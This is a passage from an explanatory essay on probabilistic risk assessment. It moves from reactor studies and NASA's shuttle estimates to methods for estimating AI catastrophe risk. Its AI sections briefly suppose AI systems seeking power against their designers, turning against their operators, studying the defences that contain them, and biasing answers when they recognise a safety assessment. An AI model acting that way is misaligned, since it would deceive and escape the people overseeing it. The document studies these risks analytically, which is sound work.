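Fukushima is also the clearest example of common-cause failure. The emergency power worked after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled it and other vital systems at several reactors. Multiplying the generators' individual failure probabilities would have given a tiny probability of losing them all, because it ignores the chance that one event disables them together.

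### The formula for model error

Chance alone could explain why the 1975 estimate was a few times too low, but it could not explain a gap of 40 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how a calculation can be that far out. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

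P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first term is the expert's figure, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed.

Flaws are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make a dosing error in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on getting the dose right. An argument can also fail because it uses the wrong theory or its model leaves something out, even if every calculation is correct.

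General Electric's argument is a good test of the formula. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that its engineers had missed a common cause that would make a shutdown fail once in 1,000 attempts.

P(failed shutdown) = 0.99 × 0.0000000000000024 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

That is 1 in 100,000, about 4 billion times General Electric's figure. The first term is so small that the answer would be the same if the engineers had calculated one in a billion or one in 10³⁰. To support even one in a million, they would have needed to be 99.9 per cent sure that they had not missed a common cause. The West German relays were a reason to be less sure than that.

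Model error matters much less when the calculated risk is higher. Allowing for a 1 per cent chance that Rasmussen's team had made a mistake, and that the true probability of a core melt was 1 in 1,000, would raise their figure only from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 17,000. That partly explains why their estimate held up so much better.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate probabilities, a flaw in a calculation could as easily mean that the danger is smaller than calculated as that it is larger. When a calculation gives one in a billion, however, almost any other figure would be higher. They suggest finding a second, independent argument. If the arguments really are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000. But two teams that learned from the same textbooks may overlook the same thing, which is a common-cause failure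 among analysts.

### Finding weak points and proving safety

PRA has been better at finding weak points than at estimating how safe a plant is. The Reactor Safety Study identified both small leaks and a complete loss of alternating-current power as important dangers. The NRC did not issue a rule on power loss until 1988, and a loss of power later caused the core meltdowns at Fukushima.

In 1990 the NRC published new estimates for Surry and Peach Bottom. The middle estimates for core damage were lower than in 1975, mainly because of plant changes and better methods, but the ranges overlapped. Analysts had also found failures that the first team had not fully recognised, such as leaks through the seals of the pumps that circulate cooling water. Counting these seal leaks raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. The total risk still fell, partly because the owner had connected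 the cooling systems of the site's two reactors so that each could back up the other.

An engineer can use such results without believing the total. If every failure probability in a model is three times too low, the most important weakness will usually still rank first and still be worth fixing. But a regulator who compares the total with a tolerable-risk limit could approve a plant whose true risk exceeds that limit.

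Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, found that the totals also depended on who did the calculation. The Callaway and Wolf Creek plants have the same design, yet according to their owners some mishaps were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Another plant, Watts Bar, was first estimated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, which has the same make and owner, but recalculation reduced that to twice as likely. Lochbaum blamed the lack of minimum standards, and objected that analysts assumed plants met all safety requirements when owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. He wanted the NRC to stop letting owners cut tests and inspections because of these numbers. In 2004 the NRC issued guidance on what makes a PRA good enough for its decisions.

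Regulators now combine PRA with older rules. Since 1995, the NRC's policy has been to use PRA as far as the data and methods allow, alongside "defence in depth", which requires several independent barriers however unlikely an accident seems. Plant owners can use PRA to support changes to their licences. Bartel reported in 2016 that many of the NRC's rules still prescribed specific equipment and procedures.

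In its 1990 report, the NRC advised caution about any calculated frequency of core damage below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because analysts might not have considered every kind of event. Stuart Russell's looser limit for human extinction, 1 in 100 million per year, is a thousand times lower. Engineers have detailed reactor designs, tested parts and thousands of reactor-years of experience, and still do not fully trust calculated frequencies below 1 in 100,000. A calculation alone therefore could not show that an AI system meets Russell's limit.

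## Estimates of space shuttle failure before and after Challenger

Nuclear regulators kept using probabilistic risk assessment after reviewers criticised its results, but NASA gave it up before designing the space shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

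### The Apollo estimate

NASA analysts calculated that Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon, had a "less than 5 percent" chance of success, according to Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The agency's administrator feared that the numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Jones, who works for NASA, takes this story from an earlier article, but the agency's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress much the same in March 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, he said the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

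The estimated chance of success seems to have been much too low. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. If each attempt had had a 5 per cent chance of success, the odds of six or more successes would have been about 1 in 10 million. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, blame the analysts' habit of using deliberately cautious failure rates for each subsystem instead of their best estimates. If a mission needs 30 independent systems to work and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of success is 74 per cent. An analyst who cautiously assumes a 1 in 10 chance of failure for each system gets 4 per cent.

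NASA could have corrected the inputs to its failure estimates, but it instead relied on lists of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The lists gave no probabilities, so they did not distinguish a part that fails once in a million flights from one that fails once in a hundred.

### Estimates made before the accident

NASA could not avoid numerical risk estimates altogether, because it planned to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, from the shuttle. The White House wanted to know the odds of an accident before approving such a launch.

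Jones describes three studies. In the earliest, analysts found that the greatest danger came from the two solid-fuel boosters, which supply most of the thrust at launch, and that solid-fuel rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this record aside and assumed that a booster would fail once in 1,000 launches, or once in 10,000. Reviewers for the Air Force complained that the study's sponsor had apparently dictated the risk levels, and thought the boosters' record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

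Other outsiders disagreed with NASA. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) includes an early analysis by Weatherwax that put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 35. A federal panel on nuclear safety in space estimated a booster failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from the results of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Its members told Congress that they "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's 1 in 100,000. They raised the difference with NASA several times and were still arguing about it when Challenger exploded.

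The outside estimates of the risk of failure varied widely because each analyst had to judge how much safer the shuttle's boosters were than older rockets. Even the lowest was 100 times NASA's figure.

### How managers and engineers reached their figures

Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that if the managers' failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The managers had not calculated that estimate. Silveira called it a "design objective" and said that NASA had reached it by engineering judgement. An agency document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

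The higher estimates came from the record of past rocket flights. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety at launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care, but not to 1 in 1,000. He doubled the rate for the shuttle because it had two boosters.

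Feynman made a similar estimate for the shuttle's three main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with 13 of the failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise in 500 uses of an engine. He asked others to estimate the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail.

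| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Feynman, for unknown problems alone | at least 1 in 500 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers disagreed among themselves, and those who worked for the manufacturer were closer to the managers than to the independent adviser. But Feynman could explain how he got his number, so people could dispute the 16 failures or his guess about the next one, while the managers' figure had no steps to dispute.

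### Seal erosion and the "safety factor of three"

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of NASA's boosters. Hot gas had eroded the rings on several flights, though the designers had not expected any erosion. On one flight in January 1985, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials said that the seals had "a safety factor of three".

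Feynman compared this to a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, which leaves a margin for flawed materials or unusually heavy traffic. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. Erosion varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, and nobody knew why, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

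Officials also modeled the erosion mathematically by fitting a curve to data from a similar material and adjusting other numbers until the model matched the damage they had seen. Some of the data points were twice as high as the curve, so for that reason alone the true erosion could easily be double the prediction. The model also did not cover gas blowing past a ring without eroding it through. The same kind of model error made General Electric's estimate of shutdown failures worthless, but here the officials knew about the poor fit.

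Engineers warned against launching Challenger because the weather was much colder than at any earlier launch. Jones explains that the formal procedure required quantitative data to cancel a flight, and that an engineer's concern was not enough. The engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe, so they lost the argument. NASA did not require such data from the managers who claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000.

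### What 24 successful flights could prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the 3/*n* rule, that record supports only a 95 per cent upper bound of about 12 per cent on the chance of a loss per flight.

| True chance of a loss per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
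| 1 in 10 | 8% |

Suppose an observer initially thought the managers' and engineers' figures were equally likely to be right. After 24 successful flights, the observer should have given the managers' figure a 56 per cent probability of being right. After the loss on the twenty-fifth flight, that probability should have fallen to about 1 in 800.

Feynman accepted that successful flights alone could never confirm a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. But he argued that if the true risk was much higher, there would be near failures, and there had been. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis showing that NASA could have calculated a much higher failure probability from the near misses before Challenger. Managers counted a flight with damaged seals as a success, when it should have raised their estimate of the risk.

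NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would be 39 per cent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would be about 1 in 1.1 million. The record refutes that estimate, but it fits any constant risk between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19, so it could not settle a dispute between engineers who favoured 1 in 50 and others who favoured 1 in 200.

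### Normalised deviance

Feynman offered two explanations for the figure. The managers might have exaggerated to keep Congress paying, or they might have believed it, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also suspected misconduct at first, but according to Jones, she found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. They had formally assessed the seal problem, classed it as an "acceptable risk" and issued the waivers the procedure required.

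Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" and attributed the disaster to "conformity, not deviance". The seals deviated from their design, the shuttle came back safely, and people accepted the same amount of damage as normal on the next flight. She thought that two things contributed to this: pressure to launch on schedule, and an organisation in which people did not see how serious the problem was.

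Feynman found the same drift in the engines. NASA's rule had been that a part could run for half as long as two test samples had lasted without failing. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, which removed the factor-of-two margin. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. But the drift was avoidable. Feynman praised the group that checked the same shuttle's flight software, where a separate team looked for faults in every new version and treated each fault as serious.

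Jones objects that better management would not have been enough. The shuttle's crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them and had no way to escape during launch, and he thinks a proper risk analysis would have led NASA to a different design. Vaughan also blamed top administrators. She argued that the Rogers Commission had made the problem look easy to fix by blaming middle managers, whom NASA could replace.

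### Columbia and the hazards outside the model

After Challenger, NASA paid for several probabilistic assessments. A study for the Galileo launch gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the loss of a shuttle, and a broader study in 1995 gave a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. A 1998 study of limited scope gave an estimate of 1 in 234.

On 1 February 2003 Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank during launch and punctured the front edge of the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that debris had hit Columbia on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and that NASA had had to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Foam struck the shuttle on many later flights, and managers came to accept the strikes as they had accepted seal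 erosion. Vaughan contributed to the board's report, which concluded that the two accidents had the same organisational causes.

Analysts had come close to identifying this danger. In the early 1990s Paté-Cornell and a colleague studied the black tiles on the shuttle's underside and attributed about 10 per cent of its total risk to them. Debris, probably from the tank's insulation, had hit one of the two tiles that had failed in flight. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon warned that NASA's new assessment was similarly divided. Separate teams modelled separate parts of the shuttle, so the assessment could miss an accident that began in one part and ended in another. Their example was debris from the tank hitting the tiles, but they did not foresee a hole in the wing's edge, which had panels of a different material.

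By 2006, after accounting for the Columbia accident, NASA's analysts ranked debris during launch as the greatest danger, with an estimated 1 in 250 chance of destroying a shuttle. That is nearly as high as the 1998 estimate for all dangers combined.

### NASA's estimates in hindsight

In 2009 NASA analysts put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues say in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that this "highly agrees" with two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weaker evidence for probabilistic risk assessment than it looks, because the analysts built their model after both accidents and knew which failures to include.

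The analysts then used the same method to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues report a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper account quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, including Challenger's. On the newspaper's figures, NASA had only a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been very lucky, or hindsight may have made the analysts too pessimistic.

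Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell sharply only after the two accidents. It rose in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam to comply with a federal directive. Far more debris then hit the shuttle, and the risk went up by about 80 per cent.

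### Asserted and calculated numbers

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed PRA just before Challenger's last flight would have found only a fifth of the true risk, because analysts did not yet understand the seals or the foam. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the PRA's figure would have been 1 in 50, a serious error, but the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

NASA had refused to do a PRA for the whole shuttle, and its managers had stated a target as if it were a finding. Their number was therefore not a failure of PRA, but it is good evidence against letting an institution assert its own level of risk. Still, a PRA would not have stopped NASA from understating the risk. In the early studies, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, the agency required analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data, including a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with no analysis behind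 it. The analysts concluded that NASA would lose a shuttle only once in several thousand flights. An AI company that supplied the inputs to its own risk assessment could understate its risk in the same way.

A realistic estimate would not necessarily have stopped the Challenger launch. NASA had an estimate of a 1 in 78 chance of failure by 1989 and flew the shuttle for another 22 years, but crews then had a better idea of the risk they were accepting. Before Challenger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA had assured the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747. Feynman thought the worst consequence of the managers' claims was that they encouraged ordinary citizens to fly, and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was among those who died on Challenger.

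Benjamin and colleagues want engineers to add a margin for dangers they have not yet recognised. If people develop a new technology under heavy time pressure and care about cost or schedule as much as safety, the hidden risk may be about four times the known risk, and in extreme cases nine times. Benjamin and colleagues derived these margins by comparing early and late failure rates of rockets, reactors and other machines. The engineers of those machines had learned about hidden dangers largely from accidents, so nobody could derive a margin for human extinction this way.

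## How estimates of AI catastrophe are made, and how far they can be checked

NASA's managers asserted a figure for the shuttle's risk, while outsiders calculated one from rocket flights and engine tests. Researchers who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record to use. Some ask many people for an estimate and report the median or the average. Others divide the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors.

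### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The aim was to find out whether people with opposing views would converge if they had to argue with each other. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics and economics. The other 80 were experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

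Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their answers along the way. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant events they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer.

| Event by 2100 | AI experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
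|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, and the difference could change a decision about spending on safety. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the experts' figure is nearly 0.4 per cent per decade, which is above the level at which such spending is justified in Jones's model. The superforecasters' figure is about 0.05 per cent per decade, which is far below that level.

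Four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with 22 people who disagreed, in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The worried participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The two sides then looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 point. Both sides could therefore interpret events up to 2030 honestly and still disagree almost as much.

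### Forecasts that have come due

In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with what had happened. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

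The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress is a reason to raise their estimate of extinction, since somebody who expects slow progress will probably also expect less danger by 2100, but it does not show how far to raise it. A forecaster who was wrong about a mathematics contest could still be right about whether people would keep control of more capable systems. The experts were surprised too, and a forecaster with a decent record on ordinary events may still habitually exaggerate the probability of rare ones.

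### The MIT survey of 272 experts

The MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* was larger and more recent, and covered the next five years instead of the rest of the century. Between September and November 2025, experts from 37 countries answered anonymously in three rounds. After each round they saw the other experts' answers and reasons and could revise their own, which is called the Delphi method. The study covered 24 types of risk. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

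A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of financial loss, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. If companies and governments continued their existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing one by late 2030. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, they still put five risks above 10 per cent and all 24 at 5 per cent or more.

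| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, existing practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are far higher than the tournament's, but they concern much smaller disasters. The Fukushima accident, which cost more than 90 billion dollars, would almost have qualified. The tournament's participants had put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill about 800 million people by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The two results do not contradict each other, and the MIT figures do not directly measure the risk of extinction.

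They are also averages, whereas the tournament reported medians. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the average is 9.9 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own fields. They describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as frequencies.

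### Carlsmith's six steps

A single number from a forecaster gives a critic little to examine, so in 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke his estimate into a chain of steps. His report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose control of its future to AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. It gives each step a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

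| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
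| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, and by 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who went through the same six steps reached totals from a tiny fraction of 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, but they could see which steps they disagreed about.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make the final estimate too low. People who are unsure about a step tend to avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, and each lower probability reduces the product. Six steps at 90 per cent each give 53 per cent, while six at 70 per cent give 12 per cent. In Carlsmith's table, adding 10 percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would raise the final estimate to 12 per cent, and subtracting 10 from each would lower it to 1.8 per cent.

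Each answer in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to keep in mind. The fifth question is about a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power and nobody has prevented it. People in that world are probably bad at controlling AI, so the chance of total loss should be higher than it seems from today's world. Someone who forgets this counts the same reasons for optimism several times, which makes the product of the probabilities too low. The product may also be too low because a single chain leaves out every other route to the same catastrophe. But it could be too high if the author chose the steps to fit a conclusion, or because a long list of vivid steps can make a story more convincing than it should be.

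### Steps that rise and fall together

This error can be very large. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If one common cause makes either all of them happen or none, the chance is 10 per cent, which is 10,000 times as high, even though the estimate for each step is the same.

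Most real cases lie between these extremes. Imagine a cyberattack with five steps, and suppose that one target in ten is badly defended. Each step succeeds 55 per cent of the time against a badly defended target and 5 per cent of the time against the others, so the average is 10 per cent. The chance that a whole attack succeeds against a random target is

0.1 × 0.55⁵ + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which is 500 times the figure for independent steps.

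AI is likely to be a common cause of success at different steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. They found that modellers who assume the steps are independent rarely justify the assumption. But each link a modeller adds between steps needs its own estimate, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these estimates can outweigh the benefit of including the links.

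When any one of several events would be enough to cause a catastrophe, positive correlation between them lowers the overall probability. If each of the MIT survey's 18 risks had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the risks were perfectly correlated, so that either all of them or none caused a catastrophe, it would be 10 per cent. The researchers did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

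That limits what anyone will learn in 2030. If the risks were independent, five years without a catastrophe would be fairly surprising, because the chance of it was only 15 per cent. If they moved together, the chance was 90 per cent, and the same result would hardly count against the experts' estimates.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the logic of a reactor study but gives up exact probabilities. Nobody can divide an AI model into parts and combine their failure rates, as an engineer would with a power grid. An AI system may also fail in a way that no designer thought of, so the paper compares assessing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

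The method begins with a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor asks what harm could follow if the system were competent and if it were not. The assessor then traces paths forward from an ability to the damage it might cause, and backward from a kind of damage to the abilities it would require. The assessor assigns each path a band for likelihood and another for severity, with bands that span powers of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the bands into a report card.

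To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the ability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. If these are 50, 20 and 1 per cent, the result is 1 in 1,000. An assessor unsure whether the last figure is 1 or 3 per cent can put the path in the same likelihood band either way.

Bands help avoid false precision, but they do not make the inputs more accurate. If all three numbers were three times too low, the result would be 27 times too low, an error larger than a whole band. The method's main advantage is wider coverage, because the assessor has to work through a full list instead of studying only the dangers people already talk about.

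### From a test score to a loss in dollars

Other researchers do want exact figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, would like a developer to be able to say that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, the expected yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars with 90 per cent confidence. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity they counted 560 possible combinations, so they keep only those that are common, realistic and likely to be affected by AI.
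2. Describe each scenario by the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps.
3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, using records of past attacks.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each estimate.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given test problem and every easier one. The experts give a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range.
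6. Draw thousands of random values from those ranges and multiply them through, which gives a spread of possible yearly losses instead of one figure.

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim 500,000 dollars, so the yearly loss is 5 million dollars. If AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attacks per group to 20, the success rate to 8 per cent and the damage to 600,000 dollars, the yearly loss rises to 28.8 million dollars. That is nearly six times as much, although no input has more than doubled. A developer who tested only whether AI made each attack more likely to succeed would miss most of the increase.

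The group also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention. It asked a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot errors in a field with many past attacks.

### Results for cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. In seven of the nine, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss compared with no AI. The expected loss rose further if AI could solve every problem in the two sets of hacking tests the paper used. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and none of the four inputs explained most of the increase.

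The sizes of the increases are much less reliable than their direction. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine studied only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that alone required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other scenarios, the team asked an AI model to answer as five imaginary experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

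The team could compare the two methods on the ransomware scenario. The AI model's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts'. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the model's. The AI model sometimes predicted less danger from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense if the more capable system can do everything the other can. The human experts also made mistakes, and one gave an estimate for criminals with AI that was a third of the figure for criminals without it.

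The tests were a poor match for some of the crimes. The team had no suitable test of an AI model's ability to deceive people, so it used hacking problems to estimate how much AI would help with steps such as deceiving an employee. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find the estimates they dispute.

The method also does not fully solve the dependence problem. The team asks for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before. In the earlier example with the badly defended targets, an attacker who has completed one step is more likely to have found a weak target, so the chance at the next step rises from 10 to about 33 per cent. An expert who used 33 per cent for all four remaining steps would get about 1 in 900 for the whole attack. That is much closer to the true 1 in 200 than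 1 in 100,000 is, but it is still more than four times too low. To get the right answer, the expert would have to take into account all the steps the attacker has already completed, not only the last one.

### Networks of causes

In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues propose a different model for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The network includes attackers, AI abilities and defences together, rather than following one attack from start to finish. It is meant to give the probability that a threat has crossed a limit that would lead a government to order an audit or a pause.

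Analysts can update such a network with new evidence. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model crosses the limit. Testers then get the model to carry out a difficult attack. They would succeed with 80 per cent of models that cross the limit and 20 per cent of models that do not. The probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31 per cent.

One drawback of these networks is the number of probabilities someone has to supply. An effect with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs a table of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities. Another drawback is that the arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers changing their methods when defenders improve, and defenders responding in turn.

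### The validation problem

Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. An insurer, for example, can check a flood model against records of floods. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none have occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of the model. The 22 experts at their workshop did not solve this problem and considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field.

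Even for cybercrime, the records are poor. Reports of the damage differ widely between sources, and databases of software flaws usually do not record whether an attacker used AI. As criminals adopt AI, researchers will also lose the group of attacks made without AI that they need for comparison.

Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give two groups of novices the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the difference in results with the increase experts predicted. They can also change an input to see how much the risk estimate changes, on the theory that errors matter little in an input that barely affects the estimate. This helps little when the risk model multiplies a chain of steps, because doubling any input doubles the estimate. A risk model whose estimates stay stable under such tests may also be consistently wrong.

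Jackson and colleagues worry that using AI models in place of experts is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A system that can recognise a safety assessment might also bias its answers.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is easier to model than loss of control because it has a record from before AI. For biological weapons, the scarcity of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on how often they happen without AI. The cyber models also draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so a biological model depends more on judgement than a cyber model does.

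No past loss-of-control events exist to supply the baseline in the third of the six steps. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control but acknowledge that this part would work differently. The "attacker" would be the AI system, whose aims nobody knows, and a test score would have to indicate both how likely the system is to turn against its operators and how capable it is of doing so. The usual assumption that a defence will keep working equally well is also weakest here, because the system might study the defence. Incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face could eventually provide some data, but only on the early steps.

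### Questions the numbers can answer

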